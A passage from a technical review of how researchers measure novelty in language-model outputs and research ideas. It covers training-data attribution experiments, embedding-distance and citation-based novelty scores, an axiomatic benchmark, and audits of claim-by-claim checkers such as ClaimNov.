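On science questions, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 89.8% when the researchers repeated the stretch unchanged. It fell to 59.4% when they replaced the 1,000 best embedding matches for each question, and to 48.3% when they replaced the best keyword matches. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 25%. In all six combinations of model size and question set, removing the embedding matches lowered accuracy less than removing the keyword matches. The embedding model dates from 2020, and a newer one might do better.

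Matching documents therefore cause some of the learning, but the model can still answer many questions without them, perhaps partly because the same information appeared earlier in training. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that many matched documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

Even repeating the same stretch of training with the same data in the same order gave slightly different models, which the researchers attribute to the way training is spread over many processors. This makes one document's effect hard to measure, because it may be smaller than the difference between two otherwise identical runs. Experimenters need larger interventions and repeated runs, and both are expensive. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduce the cost by running ten experiments within a single training run of 210 billion tokens.

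Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to check influence functions. They trained small models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact, and kept the test items that only the model trained on those sentences got right. The influence methods should have ranked those sentences highly. For one pattern ("There are few cars"), up to 86% of the ten sentences ranked most influential showed it. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly.

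Many of the sentences that lacked the pattern were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Others ranked highly because the method scales its scores in a way that favoured very short fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

These results weaken the argument that Ruis and colleagues base on missing answers. If influence rankings often fail to put a fact's supporting sentences near the top, the absence of a worked answer from the top 500 is only modest evidence that the model didn't use one. This problem has less effect on their positive finding, that documents showing a procedure influence many questions of the same type. Sindlinger and colleagues used much smaller models and a single run of each, so their figures may not hold for larger ones.

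Embedding searches can't replace influence estimates to save compute either. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, applied 12 methods to 35 fine-tuned models and found almost no correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings. They didn't test which ranking was more accurate.

Influence estimates seem more reliable for types of documents than for single documents. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Capability Provenance in Language Models*, 2026) found that the scores of single documents were too noisy in OLMo 3, so they pooled them into 576 groups by topic and format. They made the model unlearn the topics with high scores. Unlearning literature, for example, hurt its answers about social situations more than unlearning random documents from the same topics did. Results like this can show which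 part of a corpus supports an ability, but not whether a particular idea was already in the corpus.

The pattern of influence is a risky test for recombination. If the snail sentence drew on documents about snails and documents about coffee grounds, but on none that connected the two, the model would seem to have made the connection itself. But Sindlinger and colleagues looked at ordinary facts, like Warsaw being the capital of Poland, which their Wikipedia-trained model got right only when its corpus included the sentences about them. Even so, among the ten sentences with the most influence on each fact, 66% mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, and only 19% mentioned both.

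## Scoring ideas by distance from earlier work

Researchers who study how science develops were measuring recombination long before language models could propose research ideas. Some of their scores measure how unusual a paper's combination of sources is, and others measure how far the paper is from its closest neighbours. Almost all of these scores compare it with published papers, not with a model's training corpus.

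### Unusual pairs of journals

The best-known combination score comes from Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*. It treats the journals in a paper's reference list as the parts that the paper combines. For each pair of journals, a program counts how often reference lists contain both, then repeats the count in many random versions of the literature with the citations shuffled. The pair's z-score is

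$$z=\frac{\text{obs}-\text{exp}}{\sigma}$$

where obs is the real count, exp is the average count in the shuffled versions and σ is the standard deviation of those counts. If a pair appears 5 times in reality and 20 times on average after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 3, its z-score is −5. A later chapter by the same team, Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2017), *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, gives two examples from 1995. *Nature* and the *Journal of Climate* had a z-score of about 47, so authors cited them together far more often than chance would predict. *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* had a score of about −25.

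A paper with 30 references has hundreds of pairs of references. The paper's novelty score is the tenth percentile of the pairs' z-scores, the value that separates the most unusual tenth from the rest. A lower score means a more novel paper.

Uzzi and colleagues scored 17.9 million papers. Those that mostly combined very conventional pairs but also included a few unusual ones were twice as likely as others to be highly cited. This links the score to impact, but a paper can be novel without being cited.

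Comparisons with experts have given mixed results. Zhao and Zhang describe one study in which the score agreed with experts' assessments of biomedical papers, and another in which it overlapped with how interdisciplinary a paper was. In *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the score on papers that experts had recommended and tagged with reasons. They matched each paper with a novelty tag to an untagged one from the same journal issue and discipline. Papers tagged "new drug target" had more unusual journal pairs than their matches, but papers tagged "new finding" had slightly more ordinary pairs.

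Zhao and colleagues' own score, based on distances between the subject headings that librarians assign to medical papers, agreed better with the tags. But papers with at least one novelty tag scored only slightly higher on average than their matches (0.138 versus 0.135). The analysis also counted each tagged paper five times, once per round of matching, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

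A model's research idea often comes without references, so a journal score can't be calculated for it. *Measuring novelty in science with word embedding* (Shibayama, Yin and Matsumoto, 2021) replaces the journals with embeddings of the cited works' titles and measures the distances between them, but this also needs a reference list. Both methods give the same score to two papers with identical reference lists, even if one makes a new claim and the other repeats an old one.

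### Distance from the nearest papers

Other scores need only the text. They compute an embedding of the idea and of every paper in the pool, and measure distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding*, proposed the simplest of these scores, the distance from the idea $x$ to the closest earlier paper $y$:

$$\text{minimum distance}(x)=\min_y d(x,y)$$

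A problem with this score is that papers lie closer together in some fields than in others. Two further scores therefore compare an idea's surroundings with those of its neighbours. The local outlier factor, a general method for finding unusual data points, uses the $k$ papers nearest to the idea, written $N_k(x)$:

$$\text{LOF}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{y\in N_k(x)}\frac{r(x)}{r(y)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{y\in N_k(x)}\max\big(d(x,y),\,d_k(y)\big)$$

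$d_k(y)$ is the distance from $y$ to its $k$th nearest paper, and $r(x)$ is roughly the average distance from $x$ to its neighbours. A result near 1 means the idea is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. A result well above 1 means the idea is isolated.

The other score is relative neighbour density, from Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*. It starts with the average distance from a text to its $Q$ nearest papers, called ND. (A high ND means sparse surroundings, despite the name.) The score is the percentage of the idea's $P$ nearest papers whose ND is no higher than the idea's own:

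$$\text{RND}(x)=100\times\frac{\text{number of neighbours }y\text{ with ND}(y)\le\text{ND}(x)}{P}$$

Wang and colleagues set $P$ to 100 and $Q$ to 50.

Here is an example with two-number embeddings and ordinary straight-line distances. Four papers on slug control lie close together at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Four papers on finding leaks in water pipes lie far apart at (20, 0), (28, 0), (20, 6) and (28, 6). A model proposes a slug idea at (4, 1) and a leak idea at (24, 3), in the middle of the leak papers. With $k$ and $Q$ set to 2 and $P$ to 4, the scores are:

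| Score | Slug idea | Leak idea |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 3 | 5 |
| Local outlier factor | 3.1 | 1 |
| Relative neighbour density | 100 | 0 |

The leak idea is 5 away from every leak paper, so by minimum distance it is the more novel of the two. But each leak paper is 6 and 8 away from its own two nearest papers, an average of 7. The idea is closer than that to all four of its neighbours, so it gets the lowest possible relative neighbour density.

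Which score is right depends on why the leak papers are so far apart, and the coordinates don't show why. If the papers deal with very different problems, the idea fills a real gap, and an idea that combined all four might well end up in the middle like this. If the embedding model just spreads out the vocabulary of pipe engineering, the idea is ordinary.

### Testing a score by publication date

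Wang and colleagues tested their score without asking experts to label papers. Their novel examples were 80 papers that the organisers of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, had praised as novel, and 66 recent articles from the journal *Nature Medicine*. Their non-novel examples were the 99 most cited NeurIPS papers from 2015 to 2020 and the 99 most cited *Nature Medicine* papers of the past 15 years. The pool contained 28 million papers.

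The results are AUROC values, the chance that a randomly chosen novel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen non-novel one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | NeurIPS | *Nature Medicine* | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative neighbour density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |
| Average distance to the five nearest papers | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown the ten nearest papers | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |

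Average distance did best on computer science alone but did worse than guessing on the mixed set of computer science and medical papers. Typical distances differ between the two fields, so some old computer science papers scored as more novel than new medical ones. Relative neighbour density avoids this error because it compares each idea with its own surroundings. But it gives every field about the same spread of scores, so it can't show that one field is producing newer ideas than another.

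The test itself is weak. One of its non-novel examples is "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper was very novel in 2017, but it counts as non-novel because many later papers resemble it and Wang and colleagues did not limit the comparison pool to earlier work. The test therefore measures how crowded the area around a paper has become since its publication. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their non-novel examples may be too easy to spot.

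### Changing the pool

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found a way to test scores without deciding which papers are novel, partly because they had found that reviewers' novelty ratings follow a paper's overall quality. They score the same paper against two versions of the reference pool and check whether the score moves in the right direction. The benchmark has three axioms:

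1. The score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content.
2. The score should rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
3. The score should fall as the pool moves later in time, because later work is more likely to have absorbed the paper's ideas.

Each axiom has several probes, which are specific changes to the pool. For the first axiom, Liu and Zhai added an exact copy or a paraphrase of the paper to the pool. They also split the paper's title and abstract into about seven claims and reworded them. They then added a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the claims to the abstracts of similar papers in the pool, one claim per paper. In other versions, they kept the original wording or put all of the claims into one abstract.

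For the second axiom, they replaced the pool with one from a neighbouring or distant field, removed the works the paper cites, or kept only those works. For the third, they divided the pool into four periods with equal numbers of papers and also scored each paper against work published after it.

The test papers came from ten areas of AI research, such as code generation and drug discovery, with 100 papers from each. Eight of the ten systems tested produce a score or a verdict that can be turned into one:

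- minimum distance, relative neighbour density and a local outlier factor computed from titles alone;
- SemNovel, which measures the average distance to a paper's neighbours on a two-dimensional map of the pool;
- NovaScore, which uses a language model to check whether the pool already supports each of the paper's claims;
- the novelty check from the AI Scientist, an automated research system, in which a language model searches the pool;
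- RAG-Novelty, in which a language model rates a paper after receiving statistics about similar ones;
- ARC, which counts shared keywords and compares titles.

The table gives the share of papers for which each score moved in the right direction. A score that didn't move counts as a failure, and random movement would give about 0.5.

| System | Exact copy added | Paraphrase added | A quarter of the claims scattered | Pool from a distant field | Cited works removed | Later papers instead of the newest earlier ones |
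|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Relative neighbour density | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.50 | – | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| SemNovel | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NovaScore | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| AI Scientist | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
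| RAG-Novelty | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| ARC | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Minimum distance and relative neighbour density detect copies and paraphrases almost perfectly. RAG-Novelty's rating stayed the same for about half of the papers even when the comparison pool contained an exact copy. SemNovel did badly on the distant-fields probe because it redraws its map for each pool, which makes distances from different pools incomparable. When Liu and Zhai used one map for all pools, SemNovel passed that probe for at least 99% of papers.

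The other two systems needed adapted tests, which covered only the first axiom. One is a tournament in which a language model compares papers two at a time and predicts which one a conference accepted. A paper's rank fell when a copy of it joined the tournament, but it fell about as often when an unrelated paper joined. The other, OpenNovelty, compares a paper's claims with earlier work and cites its evidence. It found the planted source for every exact copy, for at least 96% of paraphrases and for 76% to 78% of papers with scattered claims. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. Liu and Zhai tested OpenNovelty on only 50 papers from each of two areas because it is so expensive to run.

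Liu and Zhai regard the axioms as necessary but not sufficient, so a system could pass every probe and still measure novelty poorly. The pools also held fewer than 2,000 papers per area, and searching the whole literature would be much harder.

### When the claims lie in different papers

The scattered-claims probe matters most for recombination because the parts of a recombined idea usually come from different documents. For example, the leak-detection method from the patent section combines ideas from a paper on water pipes and a paper on heartbeats. Its embedding could easily lie some distance from both papers, just as it would if part of the method were new. In patent terms, minimum distance is a rough test of anticipation, because it compares the idea with one earlier document at a time. To detect recombination, an evaluator has to consider several documents together.

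When Liu and Zhai scattered a quarter of a paper's claims, minimum distance fell for 66% of papers and relative neighbour density fell for 53%. Nearly all the other scores didn't change. Minimum distance can change only if one of the altered papers was the nearest or becomes the nearest.

Even when the pool contained all of a paper's claims, the average minimum distance fell only from 0.230 to 0.206, and relative neighbour density from 70.2 to 67.4, so the paper still looked almost as new as before. These small drops seem to reflect the claims themselves, because adding another paper's claims to the same abstracts left both scores unchanged.

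It is harder to say how far a score should fall, because assembling known claims into a coherent whole can itself be a contribution. Liu and Zhai accept this, so their axiom requires only that the score fall by some amount. They also expect a lower score when one earlier paper contains all the claims than when they are scattered across several, since that one paper would already have made the combination. Minimum distance met this expectation for 69% of papers and relative neighbour density for only 7%, because several fairly close papers change the density around an idea more than one very close paper does. NovaScore's average hardly depended on where the claims were, because NovaScore checks each claim separately without testing whether an earlier paper has combined them.

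Liu and Zhai also collected real disputes, because adding sentences to abstracts is artificial. From reviews for ICLR, another machine learning conference, they extracted 197 cases in which a reviewer named an earlier work that undermined a paper's claim to novelty. Adding the named work to the pool lowered the minimum distance in 25% of cases and relative neighbour density in 34%. NovaScore fell in 47 cases and rose in another 47. The embeddings did place the named work nearby, typically as the eighth closest paper in the pool. Liu and Zhai suggest that a score combining the 20 nearest papers would take the named work into account in more than half of the cases.

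### Comparing whole sets of outputs

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a whole set of outputs with a whole set of earlier works. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Charting the Parrot's Song*, argue that this suits generative models, because a model can produce endless outputs and some will resemble earlier work by chance. For $m$ outputs $x_i$ and $n$ earlier works $y_j$, and a function $k$ that measures the similarity of two embeddings, the estimate is

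$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The calculation adds the average similarity within each set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If these averages are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.35, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.3. To check whether a result could be chance, a program pools the two sets, splits them at random into new groups and recalculates, many times over. If the difference is real, the original result should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones.

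*Psittacines of Innovation?* (Mukherjee, 2024) applied this to titles for crowdfunding projects. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 6,000 titles, 20 at a time, with instructions to make each different from all previous titles. Mukherjee compared them with the titles of 25,583 real Kickstarter projects. The MMD was 0.15, whereas two samples from a single source would have given less than 0.01. It rose from 0.12 for the first 500 titles to 0.17 for the last 500, as the model used rarer words. Mukherjee argues that a model that only repeated human ideas would have produced titles with the same distribution as the human ones, and concludes that GPT-4-Turbo's titles are novel.

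The model's choice of topics and its repetitive titles explain the results more simply. Its titles were closest to those of fiction projects (0.16) and furthest from those of cookbooks (0.32), which largely reflects the topics it chose. All but nine had the same format, a product name followed by a description, such as "Nebula Echoes: A Sci-fi Graphic Novel", and the model used the name "Quantum Quests" 56 times. People's titles more often asked for help or mentioned an album or a book. MMD would also be high for a model that copied only the science fiction titles in its corpus, and low for one that invented new titles in the same styles and proportions as people do.

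Mukherjee and Chang first tested the method on handwritten digits and found that five or six samples of each were enough to tell one digit from another. They then used it to tell AI-generated paintings from human ones with seven to ten samples of each, although people can identify AI images only about 58% of the time. They take this as evidence that image generators do more than replicate their training data. But the method separates 3s from 8s just as well, and neither digit is newer, so telling AI art from human art doesn't show that the AI art is new.

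### Jargon, style and nonsense

A text's distance from earlier work seems to depend on its vocabulary as well as its topic and format. Liu and Zhai's third axiom is that a paper should look less novel when compared with later work, which has had time to absorb its ideas. None of the eight scores reliably met this axiom. The average minimum distance was 0.259 to later papers and 0.252 to the newest earlier ones. The scores did no better on the 22% of test papers that were cited by at least one paper in the later pool. Liu and Zhai suspect that the scores detect when a pool was written, since a field's language changes over time. If so, model output that describes an old idea in current jargon will look original when compared with older papers.

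Incoherent text can also score as highly novel, for the same reason that nonsense phrases scored well on n-gram rarity. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested automatic scores against scientists' ratings of ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. In 5,000 pairs of ideas, n-gram novelty, perplexity and semantic distance did little better than chance at identifying the idea the scientist had rated as more novel. However, scientists rated an idea as less novel the more it resembled their own hypothesis. Distance may therefore be more informative when measured from a well-chosen document than from a large collection.

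*GENIE* (2026) describes a way to separate some of these meanings of distance. It compares texts one feature at a time, and its developers have tested it on short stories. For each writing prompt, a language model generates about 17 questions, such as where the story takes place, and assigns each to one of six features: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere or style. Another model answers the questions for the story $d$ and for every story in a comparison population $D$, then rates how similar the answers are. The score for a feature $f$ with questions $Q_f$ is

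$$G(d,f)=\frac{1}{|Q_f|}\sum_{q\in Q_f}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D}\big(1-\text{sim}(a_q(d),a_q(p))\big)$$

where $a_q(d)$ is story $d$'s answer to question $q$. A story can thus have a rare setting and a common plot, and receives a separate score for each.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model either change one feature of a story, leaving the rest alone as far as possible, or paraphrase the story without changing its content. The table shows how much each score rose, in standard deviations. The Creativity Index is the measure of overlapping snippets described in the section on exact wording.

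| Change to the story | *GENIE* | Embedding distance | Creativity Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| New perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| New setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| New plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| New style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.43 |
| Paraphrase | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.29 |

Paraphrasing a story raised its Creativity Index more than a new plot did, and raised its embedding distance twice as much. The paper still counts embedding distance as robust to paraphrase because the change was small in absolute terms. Paraphrasing barely changed *GENIE* scores.

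Some of the edits were bizarre, including one that made a story's narrator the collective voice of some canned goods. *GENIE* measures only novelty, and quality is left to other methods. Incoherent stories could therefore get high scores, so the researchers removed them beforehand. The population consisted of 3,404 stories by 21 language models, so a high score means that a story differs from what other models write. A story with a plot that human novelists have used for centuries could still get a high score.

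## Comparing an idea with the literature claim by claim

A distance score can place an idea far from earlier papers, but it doesn't identify which part of the idea is new. Finding that part requires reading the nearest papers and comparing them with the idea claim by claim, much as a patent examiner fills in a claim chart. A claim here is usually one contribution that a paper presents as its own. Language models can now do this reading, and most automated research systems use one to screen ideas before spending computing time on them.

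### The check inside automated research systems

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 17 such systems and found that their novelty checks differ widely. In the AI Scientist system, a language model reads the idea, writes a query for Semantic Scholar (a database of research papers) and reads the titles and abstracts of the top ten results. It then gives a verdict or searches again, for up to ten rounds. If it still hasn't decided, the system discards the idea as not novel.

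CoI-Agent, another automated research system, is more lenient. It compares an idea with up to 15 search results and rejects it only if one of them is nearly identical. A rejected idea goes back to the model that proposed it, along with the matching paper, for another attempt. If the search finds nothing, the idea passes. A filter by Chenglei Si and colleagues compares the idea with one paper at a time and rejects it if any paper has both the same problem and the same approach.

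All of these checks depend on the literature search. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, cite an independent evaluation in which the AI Scientist's check classified micro-batching, a long-established way of training neural networks, as new. They partly blame keyword searches, which miss papers that describe the same idea in different words.

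The Idea Novelty Checker collects candidate papers by searching for keywords and for passages similar to the whole idea. It keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's, and a language model ranks them by how closely they match the idea in field of application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation. The model then compares the idea with the top ten papers and classifies it as novel or not, using 15 expert-labelled ideas as examples.

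Shahid and colleagues count an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a way that no paper does, or applies them in a new field. Any new combination therefore counts, including the leak-detection method from the patent section, because neither of the two earlier papers has all of its parts. The definition leaves out the examiner's second question, whether the combination was obvious. *Scideator* (Radensky, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) builds the checker into a tool for developing research ideas. When the checker rejects an idea, the tool suggests swapping the purpose, mechanism or evaluation for another one, and that change alone may be enough to meet the definition.

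Shahid and colleagues tested the checker on 32 ideas, with the ten papers for each idea fixed in advance. It agreed with the experts on 81% of the ideas. The prompt from Si and colleagues' filter, run on the same model, agreed on 78%, or one idea fewer. The AI Scientist's prompt agreed on only 47%, partly because it reached no decision on 18 ideas and so rejected them by default. The experts were two of the paper's authors, who had also labelled the examples in the checker's prompt.

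A separate experiment measured how much the search matters, using 58 ideas that were known not to be novel, 45 of them from published papers. The checker recognised 5% of them as old with keyword search alone and 90% with the full search. It recognised only 14% when papers were ranked by general relevance instead of by purpose, mechanism and so on, even though about eight of the ten papers were the same on average. The paper that showed an idea was old was presumably often among the other two. Because none of the 58 ideas was new, the experiment can't show whether the full search also makes the checker mistake more new ideas for old ones.

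### Quoting the evidence

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for peer reviewers that reads whole papers instead of abstracts. A language model extracts the paper's main task and up to three contributions, and writes three versions of a search query for each. For one paper on training AI agents, the searches returned 2,328 results, which the system cut to 73.

The model then compares the submission with one earlier paper at a time and decides, for each contribution, whether the earlier paper can refute its novelty, cannot refute it, or leaves it unclear. To refute a contribution, the model has to quote the matching passages from both papers. A program checks that the quotations occur in the texts and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if they don't. Zhang and colleagues accept that this will cause more misses because they think a false accusation does an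 author more harm. The check stops the model from inventing quotations, but the model can still misinterpret a real passage.

OpenNovelty has produced public reports on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions, but the paper leaves the comparison with human reviewers for later. The best evidence of the system's accuracy is therefore Liu and Zhai's axiomatic benchmark, where it found nearly all the copies and paraphrases planted in small pools. It can't read equations reliably and ignores figures, so it is poorly suited to judging a new theorem.

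### ClaimNov

Liu and Zhai are also among the team behind *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, which introduces a system called ClaimNov. It scores each claim separately, in five stages:

1. **Extraction.** A small language model lists the proposal's contributions, usually two or three, and labels each as a problem, a method, a result or a resource (such as a dataset). It does the same for the abstract of every paper in the pool.
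2. **Retrieval.** For each claim, a program finds the earlier claims of the same type with the closest embeddings, at most one per paper. It retrieves between 10 and 40, depending on the size of the pool.
3. **Rating.** The small model rates how far each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (covers everything of substance). The program converts the level to a number $e$ between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.
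4. **Aggregation.** The program combines the ratings into a score for each claim and one for the whole proposal.
5. **Verdict.** A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the results and passes or rejects the proposal.

To aggregate the ratings for a claim $c$, the program sorts its $k$ values of $e$ from highest to lowest and takes an average in which each counts half as much as the one before. This is the claim's coverage, $a(c)$, and its novelty is what remains:

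$$a(c)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}0.5^{\,i-1}\,e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}0.5^{\,i-1}},\qquad \nu(c)=1-a(c)$$

The proposal's score is

$$N=1-\frac{\sum_c w_c\,a(c)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where the weight $w_c$ is 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a method and 0.1 for a resource.

Suppose a proposal for the leak-detection method makes three claims and, to keep the arithmetic short, the program retrieves only three earlier claims for each. Paper A, on locating leaks with two sensors, already describes the problem of traffic noise, so it fully covers the first claim.

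| Claim | Weight | Levels | Values of $e$ | Coverage | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem: locating leaks despite traffic noise | 0.4 | 5, 3, 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Method: two sensors and a separate microphone | 0.2 | 3, 3, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Result: it also works on plastic pipes | 0.3 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

For the first claim, the coverage is (1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25) / 1.75 = 0.75. The proposal's score is

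$$N=1-\frac{0.4\times0.75+0.2\times0.46+0.3\times0.21}{0.9}\approx0.49$$

The first claim has a novelty of 0.25 although Paper A covers it completely, because the weaker matches lower the average. If the program had retrieved ten earlier claims and the other nine were unrelated, the claim would have scored 0.5. Under patent law, one document that discloses everything in a claim is enough to defeat its novelty. The weights also affect the proposal's score. If the problem and the method swapped levels, making the method the fully covered claim, the proposal would score 0.56 instead of 0.49.

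Liu and colleagues chose the weights by hand to reflect what counts as a contribution in AI research. They found no score threshold that reliably separated new claims from old ones. When a reviewer had praised one claim in a paper as novel, that claim outscored the paper's other claims only 59% of the time.

This is why a larger model makes the decision. It receives every claim with its closest matches, their levels and the abstracts of the papers they came from, and judges whether any one paper shares both the proposal's core problem and its core approach. The leak proposal should pass, because Paper A lacks the microphone and Paper B is about heartbeats, not pipes. ClaimNov therefore accepts new combinations of known parts, as Liu and colleagues intend, because most good research builds on established work.

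### The audit

The team compared ClaimNov with seven existing checks and one that they modelled on OpenNovelty. Each check received a fixed pool of papers in place of its usual search, and every check that needed a language model as its judge used Sonnet 4.6. There were 1,060 proposals in four sets:

- 400 disguised papers. Sonnet 4.6 rewrote 100 papers, all posted after its training cutoff, as research proposals. It did this four times for each paper, from a simple change of tense to a version that a hurried reader would take for an unrelated idea.
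- 400 ideas that researchers later published. Sonnet 4.6 generated 3,000 ideas from recent papers, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared their contributions with papers from before and after March 2026. The set comes from ideas with no contribution in the earlier papers and at least one in the later ones.
- 160 proposals based on conference submissions in which a reviewer had disputed one contribution by naming an earlier paper.
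- 100 hybrids, which are later-published ideas with a contribution from a known paper added.

A good check should reject the disguised papers and pass the later-published ideas and the hybrids. The disputed submissions should mostly pass too, but with the disputed claim marked as old.

A check can reject a disguised paper without having found its source. Liu and colleagues therefore reran the same disguises with the source removed from the pool. Each proposal is then new relative to the pool, so a check that compares the proposal with the pool should change its verdict. The table covers 380 of the disguises, because five of the original papers had no other papers in their pools.

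| Check | Disguises rejected | Rejected after removing the source | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Modelled on OpenNovelty | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
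| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' filter caught every disguise, but it also rejected 359 of them when there was nothing to find, so its perfect score means almost nothing. ARC and ScholarEval had no false alarms because they accepted nearly every idea. ScholarEval and ResearchAgent give ratings instead of verdicts, so the team had to choose the cut-offs. With the cut-off that best suited the data, ScholarEval would have caught 359 disguises and rejected 29.5% of the later-published ideas.

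ClaimNov caught 97% of the disguises and rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas. CoI-Agent did almost as well, and the difference isn't statistically significant once the tests allow for ideas that share a source. A variant of ClaimNov provides stronger evidence for working claim by claim. In this variant, the same judge read the eight nearest abstracts instead of the scored claims. It caught slightly more disguises (373 of the 380) but rejected 11.8% of the later-published ideas. Another variant, which rejected a proposal whenever an earlier paper established its central claim, caught all 380 disguises but rejected 56.8% of the later-published ideas.

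### What ClaimNov misses

A disguised paper is unusually easy to recognize as an old idea, because all its contributions come from one source. Ideas that a model reinvents by itself overlap less neatly with earlier work. Opus 4.6 had matched 837 of the 3,000 generated ideas to a paper that had already done the same thing. On 407 of these, ClaimNov rejected only 18%, while the version that read abstracts rejected 55%. Opus may have been wrong about some of the matches, so human annotators checked 15 and agreed that nine of the ideas had already been done. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of those nine. The version that read abstracts rejected seven, but it also rejected three of the six that the annotators considered new.

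The annotators also compared 45 of the later-published ideas with the 20 most similar earlier papers, and confirmed only 28 as new. Allowing for how the sample was drawn, about 60% of the set was new. The false-alarm rates in the table are therefore too high for the stricter checks, because some of their rejections were correct. ClaimNov rejected none of the 17 ideas the annotators judged already done. Its false-alarm rate is low partly because it rejects very little except close copies.

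The pools were also small, with 20 papers for each disguise. When Liu and colleagues enlarged them to about 200, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 hardest disguises, down from 35. A real literature search covers millions of papers. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition closer to that scale. Language models had merged two to four real papers into each of 200 fake ones, and the teams had to find the sources among 100,000 papers. On average, the best system had 85% of the sources in its first ten results and 96% in its first hundred. It used each sentence as a separate query, which worked better than using longer passages or the whole document. But the organisers had picked fake papers in which traces of the sources survived, so a thoroughly reworded idea would be harder to trace.

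ClaimNov is weakest at naming the earlier paper behind a disputed claim, which a claim-by-claim method ought to do well. For 21% of the 160 disputed proposals, its top-ranked paper matched the one the reviewer had named. Choosing the paper whose embedding was closest to the whole proposal gave a match for 37%. ClaimNov correctly passed 91 of the 100 hybrids but ranked the added paper first in only 25, while a plain keyword search did so in 74.

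Part of the problem is that the extraction stage misses claims. In 39 disputes over a resource, it extracted a resource claim from only 12 of the proposals. The reviewers' disputes are also noisy. Three annotators checked 100 of them, and a majority considered only 59 genuine. Liu and colleagues suggest using ClaimNov for the verdict and a separate search to identify the source. On the hybrids, this combination passed the proposal and identified the right paper in 67 cases, compared with 53 when CoI-Agent gave the verdict.

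Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises, verified that the harder ones preserved the original contributions, and judged them. A model may recognize an idea more easily in its own paraphrase than in another model's. ClaimNov caught 334 of 347 disguises with Sonnet as the judge, compared with 287 and 304 with judges from OpenAI and Meta. Those judges were weaker models, though, so the drop could come from their lower ability or from their not having written the disguises.

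All the proposals concern AI research, and the papers are in English. Other fields would need different weights. A weight of 0.1 for resources would be hard to defend in a field where the main contribution is often a new dataset or instrument.

### Checking ideas against what researchers published later

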